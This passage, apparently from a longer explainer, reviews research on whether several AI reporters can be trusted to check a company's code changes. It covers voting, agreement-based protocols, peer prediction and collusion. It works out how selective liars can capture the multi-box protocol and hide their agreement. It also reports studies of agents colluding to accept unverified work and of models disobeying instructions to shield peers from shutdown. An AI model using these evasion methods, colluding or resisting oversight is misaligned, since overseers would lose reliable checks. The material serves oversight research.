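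Repeated checks by one model can still remove random errors. Watts and Sokol, in *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, had six copies of a model check each response and required four approvals before releasing it. In one task, a customer-service bot had to keep a password secret from a user trying to trick it. The share of unsafe responses fell from about 22% to 3.2%.

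Watts and Sokol had predicted this share in two ways. Treating all unsafe responses as equally likely to win approval gave 2.2%, which was too optimistic. Allowing some to be more convincing than others gave 4.2%. They prove that more checks can make failures as rare as the designer likes, but only if some safe response gets a higher approval rate than every unsafe one. They admit that nobody can fully guarantee this condition. If the checkers usually approve a particular unsafe response, adding more checkers makes its approval more certain.

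The eight AI judges in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) show the same effect in maths. When the researchers took the majority of nine calls to randomly chosen judges instead of a single call, the share of correct answers approved rose from 93.1% to 95.5%, but the share of wrong answers approved also rose, from 50.7% to 53.4%. On average, the extra calls did not make an approval more trustworthy.

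### How much diversity helps

Reporters from different developers should share fewer mistakes than copies of one model. Li and Hai's results support this, with correlations of about 0.6 for different developers and about 1 for copies. But after accounting for the models' ability and the type of task, they found no clear evidence that two models from the same family shared more mistakes on bad items than two from different families. Knowing the vendors is therefore a poor way to predict which reporters will fail together.

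Designers can also try to make AI systems err in different ways. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) had AI models translate programming tasks into precise specifications, using two formal languages chosen to encourage different mistakes. This reduced shared errors but did not come close to eliminating them. When both specifications in a pair were wrong, using two languages instead of one lowered the rate at which they had the same meaning from 25.2% to 21.9% on one benchmark and from 10.1% to 5.7% on another.

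The company can also choose its voting threshold based on how bad each kind of error would be. Installing a flawed payments program is probably much worse than delaying a sound one, so it might require more than a simple majority. In Li and Hai's data, choosing the threshold this way reduced the average loss from 60.25 to 52.50 on their scale, and also accounting for correlation reduced it to 50.77. Most of the benefit came from weighing the errors, which the company could do even without a good estimate of how often its reporters err together.

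A majority vote can also be wrong when some models in the group have the right answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%, although some of those answers may have been lucky guesses. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, so when only a minority was right, most of the others had often chosen the same wrong answer.

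## Can agreement patterns pick out an honest minority?

If the company asks the same reporters about hundreds of changes, it can measure how often each pair gives the same answer. Honest reporters should usually agree because they are trying to describe the same code, while liars might each make up something different. The company could then believe the reporters that keep agreeing, even if most of the group was faulty.

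### The multi-box protocol

*Aligning Artificial Superintelligence via a Multi-Box Protocol* (Negozio, 2025) applies this idea to AI systems that surpass every human at every intellectual task. Humans might be unable to tell whether such a system is aligned (roughly, whether its goals fit human values), so the protocol has the systems check each other.

The protocol keeps several very different systems in isolated "boxes", where they cannot talk to humans or directly to each other. Each can post three kinds of item to a shared record: a proof that it is aligned, a request to modify itself, or a report that another system has hidden a secret message in its posts. The others read each item and vote to accept or reject it, without seeing each other's votes.

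A program then decides which votes were correct:

1. It measures how often each pair of systems has agreed on recent items.
2. It links any two systems whose agreement rate reaches a chosen threshold.
3. It finds the largest group in which every system has a link to every other. Negozio calls this the consistent group.
4. It treats the majority vote within this group as the truth, and a tie as a rejection.

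Systems gain reputation when they vote with the consistent group and lose reputation when they vote against that group. To leave its box, a system needs a high reputation and an alignment proof that several other high-reputation systems have accepted.

Negozio compares this to a professor whose students say they missed an exam because of a flat tyre. The professor separates them and asks each which tyre it was. Truthful students will give the same answer, but liars who forgot to agree on a tyre probably won't. To keep the systems from preparing a common story, the protocol shuts down any system caught hiding messages. It also limits each system's memory at the start, because a system with a large memory could simulate another and copy its votes.

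### What the theorem proves

Negozio proves that the consistent group will almost certainly be the set of honest members if there are enough items to compare. The theorem needs only two honest members, however many faulty ones there are. It makes two main assumptions:

- Each honest member votes correctly except for random mistakes. Its error rate is below one half, and its mistakes are independent of other honest members' mistakes.
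- Any pair that includes a faulty member agrees on each item with a probability of exactly one half.

The proof has five steps:

1. Two honest members agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their error rates are ε₁ and ε₂, the probability of this is (1 − ε₁)(1 − ε₂) + ε₁ε₂, which is always more than one half.
2. By assumption, every other pair agrees half the time on average.
3. This leaves a gap between one half and the lowest agreement rate of any honest pair. We choose a margin γ smaller than half the gap, and a threshold that is more than γ away from both ends of it.
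4. Over m items, a pair's measured agreement rate may differ from its true rate by luck. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, puts the chance of a difference of γ or more at no more than 2e^(−2mγ²). With n members there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the chance that any pair is this far off is at most n(n − 1)e^(−2mγ²).
5. If no pair is this far off, every honest pair is above the threshold and every other pair is below it. The honest members then form a consistent group, and no consistent group contains a faulty member.

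For example, suppose there are ten members and the honest ones are wrong 10% of the time. Honest pairs agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of items. The gap is 0.32, so we can use a margin of 0.15 and a threshold of 66%. The bound on the chance of failure is then 90e^(−0.045m), which falls to 1% at about 203 items.

Less accurate honest members need many more items, because their agreement rate is closer to one half. If the margin stays the same fraction of the gap, the numbers for ten members are:

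| Honest error rate | Agreement between honest members | Items needed for a 1% failure bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 82% | about 203 |
| 20% | 68% | about 640 |
| 30% | 58% | about 3,240 |

Even after the program finds the honest members, their verdict on an item can be wrong. If there are only two, each wrong 10% of the time, both will accept a sound proof 81% of the time and an unsound one 1% of the time. Since ties count as rejections, the pair would rarely release a dangerous system, but they would reject about one sound proof in five.

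### Why this does not contradict the majority limit

The majority limit covers any behavior by faulty members, including coordinated lies. Negozio's theorem is severely restricted because it covers only faulty members that agree with everyone else exactly half the time.

Suppose a faulty member is right about an item with probability a, and its answer is independent of the honest members' random mistakes. It agrees with an honest member when both are right or both are wrong, so the assumption requires

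a(1 − ε) + (1 − a)ε = ½.

Since ε is less than one half, the only solution is a = ½, so the faulty member must have exactly a 50% chance of being right on every item. The assumption therefore excludes a member that usually tells the truth and lies only when it matters.

Negozio justifies the assumption by pointing out that the systems are very different, cannot communicate and cannot see each other's votes. Even if this isolation prevents coordination, it does not make a faulty member vote at random. A faulty member that tells the truth about 99% of items will agree with honest members on nearly all of them, without any communication.

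Faulty members that always lie would also break the assumption. The students could choose between four tyres, but a vote to accept or reject has only one wrong answer, so two members that always vote the wrong way always agree with each other. If six members did this and four were honest, the six would be the largest consistent group. With five on each side, Negozio's program would pick whichever group it found first, which is the same failure as in the two-halves argument.

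### Lying about 5% of items

Selective liars can win without forming a group of their own. Suppose that four of the ten members are honest and wrong 10% of the time. The other six follow the same policy: they lie about the same 5% of items and tell the truth about the rest. A faulty member and an honest one then agree on

0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 86% of items.

This is well above the 66% threshold. Honest members agree with each other on 82% of items, and faulty members always agree with each other, so all ten join one consistent group. The six faulty members are a majority of that group, so whenever they lie, the protocol treats their lie as the truth. The protocol does no better than a simple vote of all ten members.

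On the items where the six lie, the honest members that vote correctly then lose reputation and the liars gain it. If alignment proofs make up only a small share of all items, the liars could tell the truth about everything else and lie only about the proofs that decide which systems leave their boxes.

A higher threshold makes things worse, because honest members agree with each other less often than they agree with the liars. At 84%, the largest consistent group would be the six liars and one honest member, and at 90% it would be only the six liars.

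The liars' perfect agreement might look suspicious, but they could hide it by also making random mistakes on 10% of the items that they don't lie about. The agreement rates would then be:

| Pair | Liars are otherwise always right | Liars also make random mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Two honest members | 82% | 82% |
| One honest and one faulty | 86% | 78% |
| Two faulty members | 100% | 83% |

In both versions, all ten members still form one group at the 66% threshold.

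Measuring accuracy more precisely would not help the company find the liars. In the first version, the liars are correct on 95% of items, while honest members are correct on 90%. A company that knew every member's exact accuracy and trusted the most accurate members would choose the liars.

The company could still notice that something was wrong by looking at individual items. Over 1,000 items, the six liars would vote against all four honest members about 33 times. Independent honest mistakes would produce this split only about once in 10,000 items. But the same votes could mean either that the six share a lie or that the four share a blind spot.

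Negozio suggests an extra safeguard. Several separate groups would run the protocol, and each would nominate one system for release. These candidates would examine the other groups' full records, and none would be released until all of them approved. A single aligned candidate could block the release, so this works if at least one group nominates an aligned system. If selective liars control every group, it adds no protection.

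### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

The multi-box theorem addresses a new version of an old statistical problem. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) estimated how often observers compiling patient records make mistakes when nobody knows the true answers. In their model, each observer has a fixed probability of giving each possible response for each true answer. Given the true answer to an item, one observer's mistake tells us nothing about whether another made one.

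Their method begins with a guess at the true answers, usually the majority vote. It uses this guess to estimate each observer's error rates, then uses them to improve the guess by giving more weight to the better observers. It repeats these two steps until the results stabilize. The method can settle on a poor solution if the first guess is bad, as Parisi, Strino and colleagues (2013) explain in *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data*.

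Three reporters are enough to show how agreement can reveal accuracy. Let a reporter's score be twice its accuracy minus 1, so that a reporter that is always right scores 1, one that guesses scores 0, and one that is always wrong scores −1. Suppose each reporter is equally accurate on safe and unsafe changes, and their mistakes are independent. Then for any two reporters,

2 × (agreement rate) − 1 = (first score) × (second score).

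Suppose A and B agree on 74% of changes, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%. The three products are then 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. We can find A's score by multiplying the two products that include A and dividing by the third:

(A's score)² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64.

A's score is therefore 0.8 or −0.8. If it is 0.8, B's must be 0.6 and C's 0.4, so the company can work out, without knowing the correct answer to any question, that A, B and C are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time.

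If A's score is −0.8, however, B's is −0.6 and C's is −0.4, and the three are right only 10%, 20% and 30% of the time. The agreement rates are the same in both cases. More questions or more reporters would not tell us which case is true, because reversing every true answer would make every right vote wrong without changing any votes.

The usual remedy is to assume that most reporters do better than chance. Parisi and colleagues made this assumption in 2013, and *Ensemble Learning with Unsupervised and Semi-Supervised Models for New Physics Searches* (2026) uses it for software that looks for new particles. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) applies Dawid and Skene's model to AI judges and chooses whichever of the two solutions agrees better with the majority vote.

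This requirement is much weaker than a reliable majority, since a reporter that is right 55% of the time would meet it. Honest AI systems doing ordinary work could plausibly meet it. They are less likely to meet it on the changes that worry the company most, because reporters that do well overall may miss most of the subtle flaws. If most reporters were worse than chance on a set of difficult changes, the method would choose the reversed solution and rate the best reporters as the worst.

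In Negozio's theorem, every faulty member has a score of zero, which removes the ambiguity. Honest members score above zero by definition, so any two members that agree more than half the time must both be honest. If faulty members could have negative scores, two of them could agree as often as two honest members.

### Groups that share a false answer

Parisi and colleagues also studied what happens when some reporters form what they call a cartel, a group whose members try to give the answers in a shared script. The script may have nothing to do with the truth. Their method ranks reporters by finding the strongest pattern in how the answers vary together. Without a cartel, that pattern comes from the truth, but a cartel adds a second pattern that comes from its script.

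If the script is unrelated to the truth, the side with the larger sum of squared scores is stronger. A cartel member's score measures how accurately it follows the script. With enough questions, the method completely ignores a cartel on the weaker side, while a simple majority vote would still count its members' votes.

A disciplined cartel does not need a majority to win. Suppose the honest reporters are right 90% of the time and the cartel follows its script perfectly. Each honest reporter then adds 0.8² = 0.64 to its side and each cartel member adds 1:

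| Honest reporters | Cartel members | Honest total | Cartel total | Stronger pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3 | 4.48 | 3 | the truth |
| 6 | 4 | 3.84 | 4 | the script |

Four conspirators can therefore mislead this method even when six of the ten reporters are honest, because only the honest ones make mistakes. Parisi and colleagues simulated 100 programs, most of them much less accurate than this. When 20 belonged to a cartel, their method was still nearly perfect, while the majority vote did much worse. When the cartel grew too large, every method they tried failed.

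Other methods tolerate more conspirators, but they still need a majority whose errors fit an assumed pattern. *Crowdsourcing with Arbitrary Adversaries* (Kleindessner and Awasthi, 2018) studies paid workers who label data. Its method allows almost half the workers to err as often as they like and to coordinate their errors in any way. The rest must follow a simplified version of Dawid and Skene's model, in which each worker has a single error rate.

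Traganitis and Giannakis (2021), in *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing*, first divide workers into two groups and then decide which group is honest. To form the groups, they look for workers whose agreement rates fit the pattern that independent honest workers would produce. For yes-or-no questions, this step needs at least five honest workers but not an honest majority. The agreement rates do not show which group is honest, so Traganitis and Giannakis either assume that most workers are honest or use one worker they already trust.

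A test of this method used 60 simulated workers and 5,000 items. The adversaries all gave the same wrong answer on some items. When they told the truth about the rest, the method identified them almost perfectly. It had more trouble with adversaries that imitated honest workers' random mistakes. When these made up 30% of the workers and lied about only a few items, the method put everyone in one group and detected none of them. Adversaries that lied about more items were easier to find. The company's most dangerous reporters lie rarely and otherwise look ordinary, so they are the hardest to detect this way.

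The company could also judge some items itself. *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (2016) shows that a reliable minority can be useful if the person in charge rates a limited number of items, and that this number does not grow with the size of the group. This outside check would be hard to apply to flaws that the company's engineers cannot recognise.

### When mistakes are not independent

Dawid and Skene's model treats agreement as evidence of accuracy, so shared mistakes make reporters look better than they are. Suppose three reporters are each right 80% of the time. If their mistakes were independent, each pair would agree on 68% of changes. But if they shared most of their mistakes, each pair might agree on 90%. The calculation from the three-reporter example would then give each a score of about 0.89, and the company would think each was right 95% of the time. AI judges often share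 mistakes, as *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) confirmed with a panel of nine.

Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, prove that if AI systems' mistakes may depend on each other in any way, the votes alone provide no information even about the share of items that are truly positive. For the company, this would be the share of changes that have a flaw. If the reporters produced the same mix of votes for flawed changes as for sound ones, the company would see exactly the votes that it did see, whatever the share of flawed changes.

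The result still holds if we assume that flawed changes attract at least as many "unsafe" votes as sound ones, because "at least as many" allows the numbers to be equal. The company needs to know from some other source how much better than chance the votes are. Suppose that the majority calls 30% of changes unsafe, and that outside tests show two things about the majority vote:

- It catches at least 90% of flawed changes. The 30% must then be at least 0.9 times the true share, so the true share is at most 33.3%.
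- It wrongly rejects at most 20% of sound changes. If the true share is θ, the 30% can be at most θ + 0.2(1 − θ), so θ is at least 12.5%.

The company can therefore conclude that between 12.5% and 33.3% of the changes are flawed, without assuming anything about how the reporters' mistakes depend on each other. This conclusion relies on the outside tests being valid for these changes, and it does not show which changes are flawed.

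### Alarms based on logic alone

Disagreement can prove that at least one reporter has made too many mistakes, even without outside tests. Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges*, starts from the fact that two judges who give different answers to the same question cannot both be right. Suppose reporters A and B disagree about 30 of 100 changes. At least one of them is wrong each time, so together they have made at least 30 mistakes, and one of them has made at least 15. If the company requires every reporter to be right about at least 90% of changes, it knows that A or B has failed, whether or not their mistakes are independent.

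The alarms can work even if the company knows only how often each judge gave each answer. Corrada-Emmanuel uses 25 items from MT-Bench, a test in which graders compare two chatbots' replies and decide whether the first is better, the second is better, or they are tied. Two graders gave these answers:

| Grader | First is better | Second is better | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 4 | 18 | 3 |

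Suppose each grader must be right about more than two-thirds of the items of each kind. Grader 2 chose the first reply only four times, so the first reply can be better in at most five items. If there were six, four right answers would be exactly two-thirds, which is not enough. Similarly, grader 1 chose the second reply ten times, which allows at most 14 items of that kind, and grader 2 chose a tie three times, which allows at most four true ties. That makes at most 23 items, but there are 25, so at least one grader has failed the requirement, whatever the right answers are.

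Corrada-Emmanuel reports that the alarm would already go off at a 50% requirement, and a companion paper, *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025), puts the trigger at 46%. These figures appear to be wrong. If grader 2 had been right about everything, grader 1 would have been right about three of the four items where the first reply was better, ten of the 18 where the second was better, and all three ties. Both graders would have passed a 50% requirement. The method is still sound, but it proves less in this example than the papers claim.

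A correctly implemented alarm never goes off falsely if every question has a right answer. If some questions have none, the alarm may go off because of the test itself. This is a concern for MT-Bench, where human experts agreed only about 80% of the time. The company could treat a proposed answer key as another judge, but the alarm could not show whether the key or one of the judges was wrong.

For the same reason, an alarm cannot show which reporter is faulty. Corrada-Emmanuel compares it to a smoke alarm, which can't show what is burning. In the example with four honest members and six selective liars, two honest members disagree on about 18% of items, so they can't both be more than 91% accurate. Two of the liars never disagree, so comparing them would never set off an alarm. If all five of the company's reporters called every flawed change safe, their answers would be consistent with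 a perfect score.

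## Would dishonest AI systems tell the same lie?

The majority limit describes a worst case in which the faulty reporters work together. If they don't, the company can usually tell who is faulty even when half the group is. Suppose the payments change has a flaw, A and B are reliable, and C and D are faulty. If C and D vouch for each other and accuse A and B, the check record is consistent with either pair being faulty. If they instead toss a coin for each of their six verdicts, the chance of producing that record is only 1 in 64. In every other case, the company can tell from the record that C and D are faulty.

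However, C and D can create the ambiguous record without a plan, because each reads the other answers before giving its verdicts. If both have answered "safe", each can approve of whoever agrees with it and accuse everyone else, which is roughly what honest reporters do. It is harder for liars to give the same false answer in the first place.

How easily dishonest AI systems can tell the same lie depends on the question. When a change has a flaw, the only false answer is "safe", so two systems that both want to hide the flaw will agree without conferring. To discredit a sound change, they would have to invent a flaw, and if they hadn't conferred they would probably invent different ones. The company can therefore make false alarms harder to coordinate by asking exactly where the flaw is, but this doesn't stop the systems from agreeing that a flawed change is safe, which is the more dangerous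 lie.

### The case that designers can prevent collusion

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, argues that designers can readily avoid collusion, meaning secret cooperation between AI systems against the people who use them. He makes the case in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025), which restates a section of his earlier report *Reframing Superintelligence*. He is concerned with systems that answer questions, and he thinks his argument holds even if they are far more capable than any human. Whether they collude depends on their circumstances:

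| Collusion is easier when | Collusion is harder when |
|---|---|
| there are few systems | there are many |
| it works even if some refuse to join | one refusal ruins it |
| the systems have similar histories and goals | their histories differ and their goals conflict |
| they can communicate freely | they have few channels |
| they make repeated decisions and see each other's actions | they make one-off decisions and see little |
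| they all know that these conditions hold | they lack this shared knowledge |

Drexler points out that the conditions on the right are often good engineering anyway. Designers get better answers by having different systems compete, and they catch more errors by using critics with different training. They can also have a system start each problem with no memory of earlier ones.

Some evidence suggests that collusion between AI agents can depend on memory. In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) had pairs of AI agents repeatedly check each other's work. The rule was to accept work only after seeing the complete evidence, which was too long for them to send. They earned points when a verdict matched the quality of the work, and many pairs learned to ignore the rule and accept each other's summaries. Cahyono took 15 such pairs for each of three models and told them that the rewards had stopped.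 They still accepted each other's unverified work in 56%, 100% and 97% of rounds, depending on the model. When he erased both agents' memories, every pair stopped accepting unverified work.

Replacing one agent was less effective. Without rewards, the new agent followed the rule, but the remaining agent mostly kept breaking it. If the rewards continued, many pairs soon colluded again, even when the new agent was a different model. This collusion was fairly mild, since the agents could not have accepted any work without breaking the rule. Once they could send complete evidence, they accepted only two of 135 pieces of work that Cahyono had deliberately made faulty.

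Limiting communication may be harder than erasing memory. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), about 1,200 OpenAI agents found one another and cooperated on a test that OpenAI meant them to take independently.

If the company uses a majority vote, three liars out of five reporters can approve a flawed change even if the other two refuse to lie. The company could instead block any change that a single reporter calls unsafe. A flawed change would then get through only if all five reporters called it safe, but one faulty reporter could block every sound change.

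Drexler suggests that any one critic might expose a deception, but someone has to be able to tell that the critic is right. If four reporters say "safe" and the fifth describes a flaw too subtle for the engineers to confirm, the company has one reporter's word against that of four others. Adding reporters helps only if the new ones are less likely to lie than the old ones, because otherwise the number of faulty reporters grows with the group.

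### The case that capable systems would collude

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction, replied when Drexler posted his argument on an internet forum. If twenty systems much smarter than humans could all do better by cooperating, Yudkowsky wrote, it would be hubris to think that humans could make them betray each other. They might find a strategy that no human had considered. As a rough example, he suggested that each system could, without exchanging messages, imagine the range of systems it might be dealing with and cooperate if enough of them seemed likely to do the same.

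In Yudkowsky's view, even systems with different goals could gain from working together, as long as those goals were not exact opposites, since they could divide whatever they won.

Drexler answered that it would take something like a theorem to justify dismissing such a promising approach. He claims only that some arrangements prevent collusion, so an example of one that fails does not refute him. Yudkowsky did not expect anyone to produce a formal proof. He agreed that some possible set of superintelligent systems must exist in which one would betray the others, but he doubted that current training methods could produce a useful set.

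Yudkowsky and Drexler disagreed less about weaker systems. Yudkowsky accepted that these might fail to cooperate, but asked what they could do to protect the world from stronger ones. Drexler thought they could help build defences by doing narrow tasks in engineering and planning. The company's five reporters, working on a routine payments change, are more like these weaker systems than like the superintelligent ones Yudkowsky had in mind.

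Yudkowsky later wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Nate Soares. A page on its website, *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, argues that misaligned AI systems would have the strongest reason to collude if humans used them to work out how to align a superintelligence, because success would end those systems' chances of ever gaining power. This is also the work on which humans would most need them to be honest. The page notes that AI models can already send each other secret messages, even when developers trained them separately.

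### Reaching the same lie separately

Drexler and Yudkowsky differ mainly on whether a shared lie requires communication. Limited channels, erased memories and one-off decisions make it harder for systems to agree on a lie, but these measures are much less useful if each system would choose the same lie by itself.

Shared training could lead AI systems to tell the same lie even if they have no interest in helping each other. Suppose D and E are both evaluation simulators, which have learned to say what the company's engineers would say. Neither knows the other exists. When a flaw is too subtle for the engineers to notice, both will answer "safe". Keeping D and E apart cannot prevent this, but training them on different people's judgments might.

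Systems may also coordinate by choosing whatever answer stands out, which economists call a focal point. In the flat tyre story, students who never spoke may still name the same tyre if it is the most obvious choice.

Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, measured this kind of matching in more than 20 models. They used the probability that two randomly chosen players give the same answer:

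C = Σ mⱼ(mⱼ − 1) / (n(n − 1)),

where n is the number of players and mⱼ is the number who choose answer j. Suppose ten students lie about the tyre. If seven name the front left and one names each of the others, C is 42/90, or 47%. If they chose at random, C would average 25%.

The questions came from earlier experiments with about 50 people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. When told simply to pick an answer, models matched each other more often than people did. When told to coordinate, models were competitive with people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones, where the obvious choice often depended on culture. Models from the same family matched more often than a mixed group, and longer reasoning did not help.

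These were open games in which nobody had a reason to lie, but the results cast doubt on the multi-box protocol's assumption that isolated liars match only by chance. Models often relied on cues such as the order of the options, and one tended to choose the first option listed. As a partial defence, the company could weaken this cue by giving each reporter the possible answers in a different order.

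### Rewarding honest answers

If the company cannot stop liars from telling the same lie, it could try to make honesty more rewarding. Peer prediction does this by scoring each reporter on how well its answer predicts the answers of others. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser designed it in *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (2004) for cases such as product reviews, where nobody can check an opinion against a known truth.

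Their method uses a proper scoring rule, which is a way of paying people for stating probabilities. A rule is proper if people expect to earn the most by stating the probability they really believe. The logarithmic rule, for instance, pays the logarithm of the probability that a person gave to whatever happened. In peer prediction, reporters don't state probabilities. The scoring system works out what A's answer implies about B's answer, and a common version gives A a score of

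ln P(B's answer, given A's answer) − ln P(B's answer).

A's score is positive if its answer made B's answer easier to predict.

Suppose half of all changes have a flaw, and honest reporters are right 80% of the time, with independent mistakes. Two honest reporters then match on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of changes. Without seeing A's answer, the chance that B says "safe" is 50%. A therefore scores ln(0.68/0.5) = 0.31 for a match and ln(0.32/0.5) = −0.45 for a mismatch. If B is honest, A's results are:

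| What A does | How often it matches B | A's average score |
|---|---|---|
| Reports what it believes | 68% | 0.07 |
| Always says "safe" | 50% | −0.07 |
| Reports the opposite of what it believes | 32% | −0.21 |

A does best by being honest, and so does B if A is honest. Economists call this a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which nobody can gain by changing strategy alone. Unfortunately, it isn't the only one. The scores also depend on whether the scoring system keeps assuming honest answers or learns its probabilities from the answers that reporters actually give:

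| What A and B both do | How often they match | Average score if the system assumes honesty | Average score if it learns from the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report what they believe | 68% | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Report the opposite | 68% | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Always say "safe" | 100% | 0.31 | 0 |
| Say "safe" if the change has an even reference number | 100% | 0.31 | 0.69 |

Every row in the table is an equilibrium. Reversed answers score as well as honest ones because they are equally predictable. If the system assumes honesty, two reporters that always say "safe" without reading the code score higher than honest ones.

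Later methods fix this last problem by comparing answers on several items. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016) introduced one called Correlated Agreement. For a yes-or-no question, it rewards A for matching B on the same change and subtracts a penalty when A's answer on one change matches B's answer on another. Honest reporters earn 68% − 50% = 18 points on average, and reporters that always say "safe" earn 100% − 100% = 0. *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (2021) explains that with more than two possible answers, the designer must also know which pairs of answers tend to occur together.

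Reversed answers still earn 18 points. *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks* (2019) has the same gap because its guarantee that honesty earns strictly more does not cover strategies that only swap the labels.

Reporters that use the reference number would do better still, with 100% − 50% = 50 points. The guarantees don't apply to them because they cover only reporters that base their answers on their own assessment of the item. Evaluation simulators could benefit in the same way. If D and E both predict the engineers' verdicts perfectly, they will match every time and outscore honest reporters, which sometimes make different mistakes.

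### Peer prediction with language models

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) tried peer prediction on language models. In its version, a small model called the expert estimates how probable one participant's written answer is, with and without seeing another participant's answer. The expert can be much weaker than the participants because it only has to predict answers, not decide which is right.

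They prove that honesty is an equilibrium, and that no other equilibrium pays more, if all participants and experts have the same beliefs about how answers are related. If their beliefs differ, honesty is still approximately an equilibrium when there are enough participants and enough experts from the same population. It is sufficient to have at least

16K/ε × ln(K/ε + a/δ)

of each. Here K limits how much beliefs can vary and how much one answer can reveal about another, ε is the most that a participant could gain by lying, a is the number of possible answers, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. With K = 1, ε = 0.1, a = 2 and δ = 5%, the formula requires 626 participants and 626 experts.

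The experiments used far fewer participants and experts. In one, the participants were four copies of Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, and one copy was instructed to deceive. The only expert had 135 million parameters. Qiu and colleagues first trained a model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. Training it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores then restored most of the lost accuracy. Training on these scores worked better than having a 7-billion-parameter model grade the answers directly.

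Peer prediction was most useful when the participants were much larger than the expert. A model that graded answers directly did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times its size, while peer prediction still worked when the participants were more than 100 times larger than the expert. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a weak expert has to rely on the participants' answers, so a misleading answer damages its predictions more and gets a lower score.

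The scores are much less dependable on single questions. An honest model outscored its deceptive twin on 44% to 81% of questions, depending on the pairing of expert and participant. The company needs to know about one payments change, so an average over thousands of questions is of limited use. It would also have to choose a good expert. Qiu and colleagues propose choosing one using questions with known answers, but an expert that works well on those might do badly on flaws the engineers cannot recognise.

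The theorems cover a participant that lies while the others are honest, not collusion. When Qiu and colleagues varied the number of liars among four participants, a 7-billion-parameter expert scored a single liar below the honest participants, but scored the liars above them when there were two or three. With a 360-million-parameter expert, honest participants still scored higher when two of the four lied, and the results were mixed when three did. This does not contradict the majority limit, because the expert had long written answers and some knowledge of its own to go on, not just a table of verdicts.

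### Reporters that do not want the reward

Peer prediction can influence a reporter only if the reporter cares about its score, however large the rewards are. In the example with two honest reporters, reversing one answer lowers A's score by about 0.27 on average. An honest reporter scores about 66 over 1,000 changes, so lying about a single change lowers its total by only 0.4%. A reporter with even a modest interest in getting a flawed program installed will therefore lie about that change.

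Developers can avoid this difficulty by using the scores in training, as Qiu and colleagues did. Training changes the system directly, whether or not it wants a high score. But this again trains the system on its behaviour alone, which cannot guarantee that it is honest.

Rewards may also become less effective as systems become more capable. The website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* compares the situation to a city of sociopaths ruled by a few children. The children use a chest of treasure to reward anyone who informs on a plot, which works only until the sociopaths can take the chest for themselves.

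In Cahyono's experiment, changing the rewards had little effect even on models that could not seize anything. When pairs lost 10 points for each unverified acceptance, with no explanation, the three models still accepted without verifying in 66%, 100% and 98% of rounds, not a significant change. The penalty equalled the reward for a correct verdict, so it may have cancelled the reason to accept without giving the agents a reason to refuse. Adding a message that named the violation reduced the rate to 19% for one model but only to 82% and 86% for the other two.

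### Do models go easy on other models?

The AI critics in Drexler's proposal have to be willing to criticise other systems. Several recent experiments have tested whether AI judges favour models from their own family, meaning models by the same developer that share a design or training data. In *Play Favorites* (2025), Claude and GPT judges gave higher scores to their own families, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. The effects were small but could change which of two similar models ranked higher.

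*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found a larger effect. Eight judges each ranked eight answers to medical questions without being told which model had written them. On average, judges ranked answers from their own model family 1.27 places higher than other judges did. This figure includes each judge's ranking of its own answer, so the judges may mainly have been favouring themselves.

Other results are mixed. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Gemma and Llama judges favoured their own families by 3.8 and 2.6 percentage points, but a Qwen judge was 2.8 points harsher on its own. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found no significant preference in any of the three families it tested, after using human ratings to adjust for differences in quality. Without that adjustment, a judge could appear biased when its own family's answers are in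 fact better. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites research on other possible causes, including a preference for models that behave like the judge and for text that the judge finds predictable.

Ranking two good answers is also different from accusing another system of lying, especially if the accusation will lead to its removal. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter and colleagues, 2026) tested how eight leading models behaved when another model faced shutdown. All eight sometimes disobeyed instructions in order to protect it, without being asked to. They did so more often when the other model had cooperated with them in the past, but sometimes even when it had been uncooperative.

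*Peer Preservation in LLMs* (2026) repeated some of these tests on five of the models and found the same pattern in most cases. It also replaced the threatened AI system with a human employee who would lose their job after a bad evaluation. The models protected the human about as much as they had the AI system, which suggests they were not showing special loyalty to other AI systems. For the company, the motive would not change the effect on the check record.

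Even one lenient reporter can keep a faulty one from being identified. Suppose D and E are faulty and vouch for each other, and the company needs three accusers to identify either. If C knows that D lied but calls it reliable to save it from withdrawal, D has only two accusers and goes unidentified. C then counts as faulty too, because it misreported what it believes, even if its answer about the code was honest. That makes three faulty reporters out of five, more than the majority limit allows. The company might reduce this risk by hiding which system wrote each answer and not telling the reporters what will happen to the systems they accuse.

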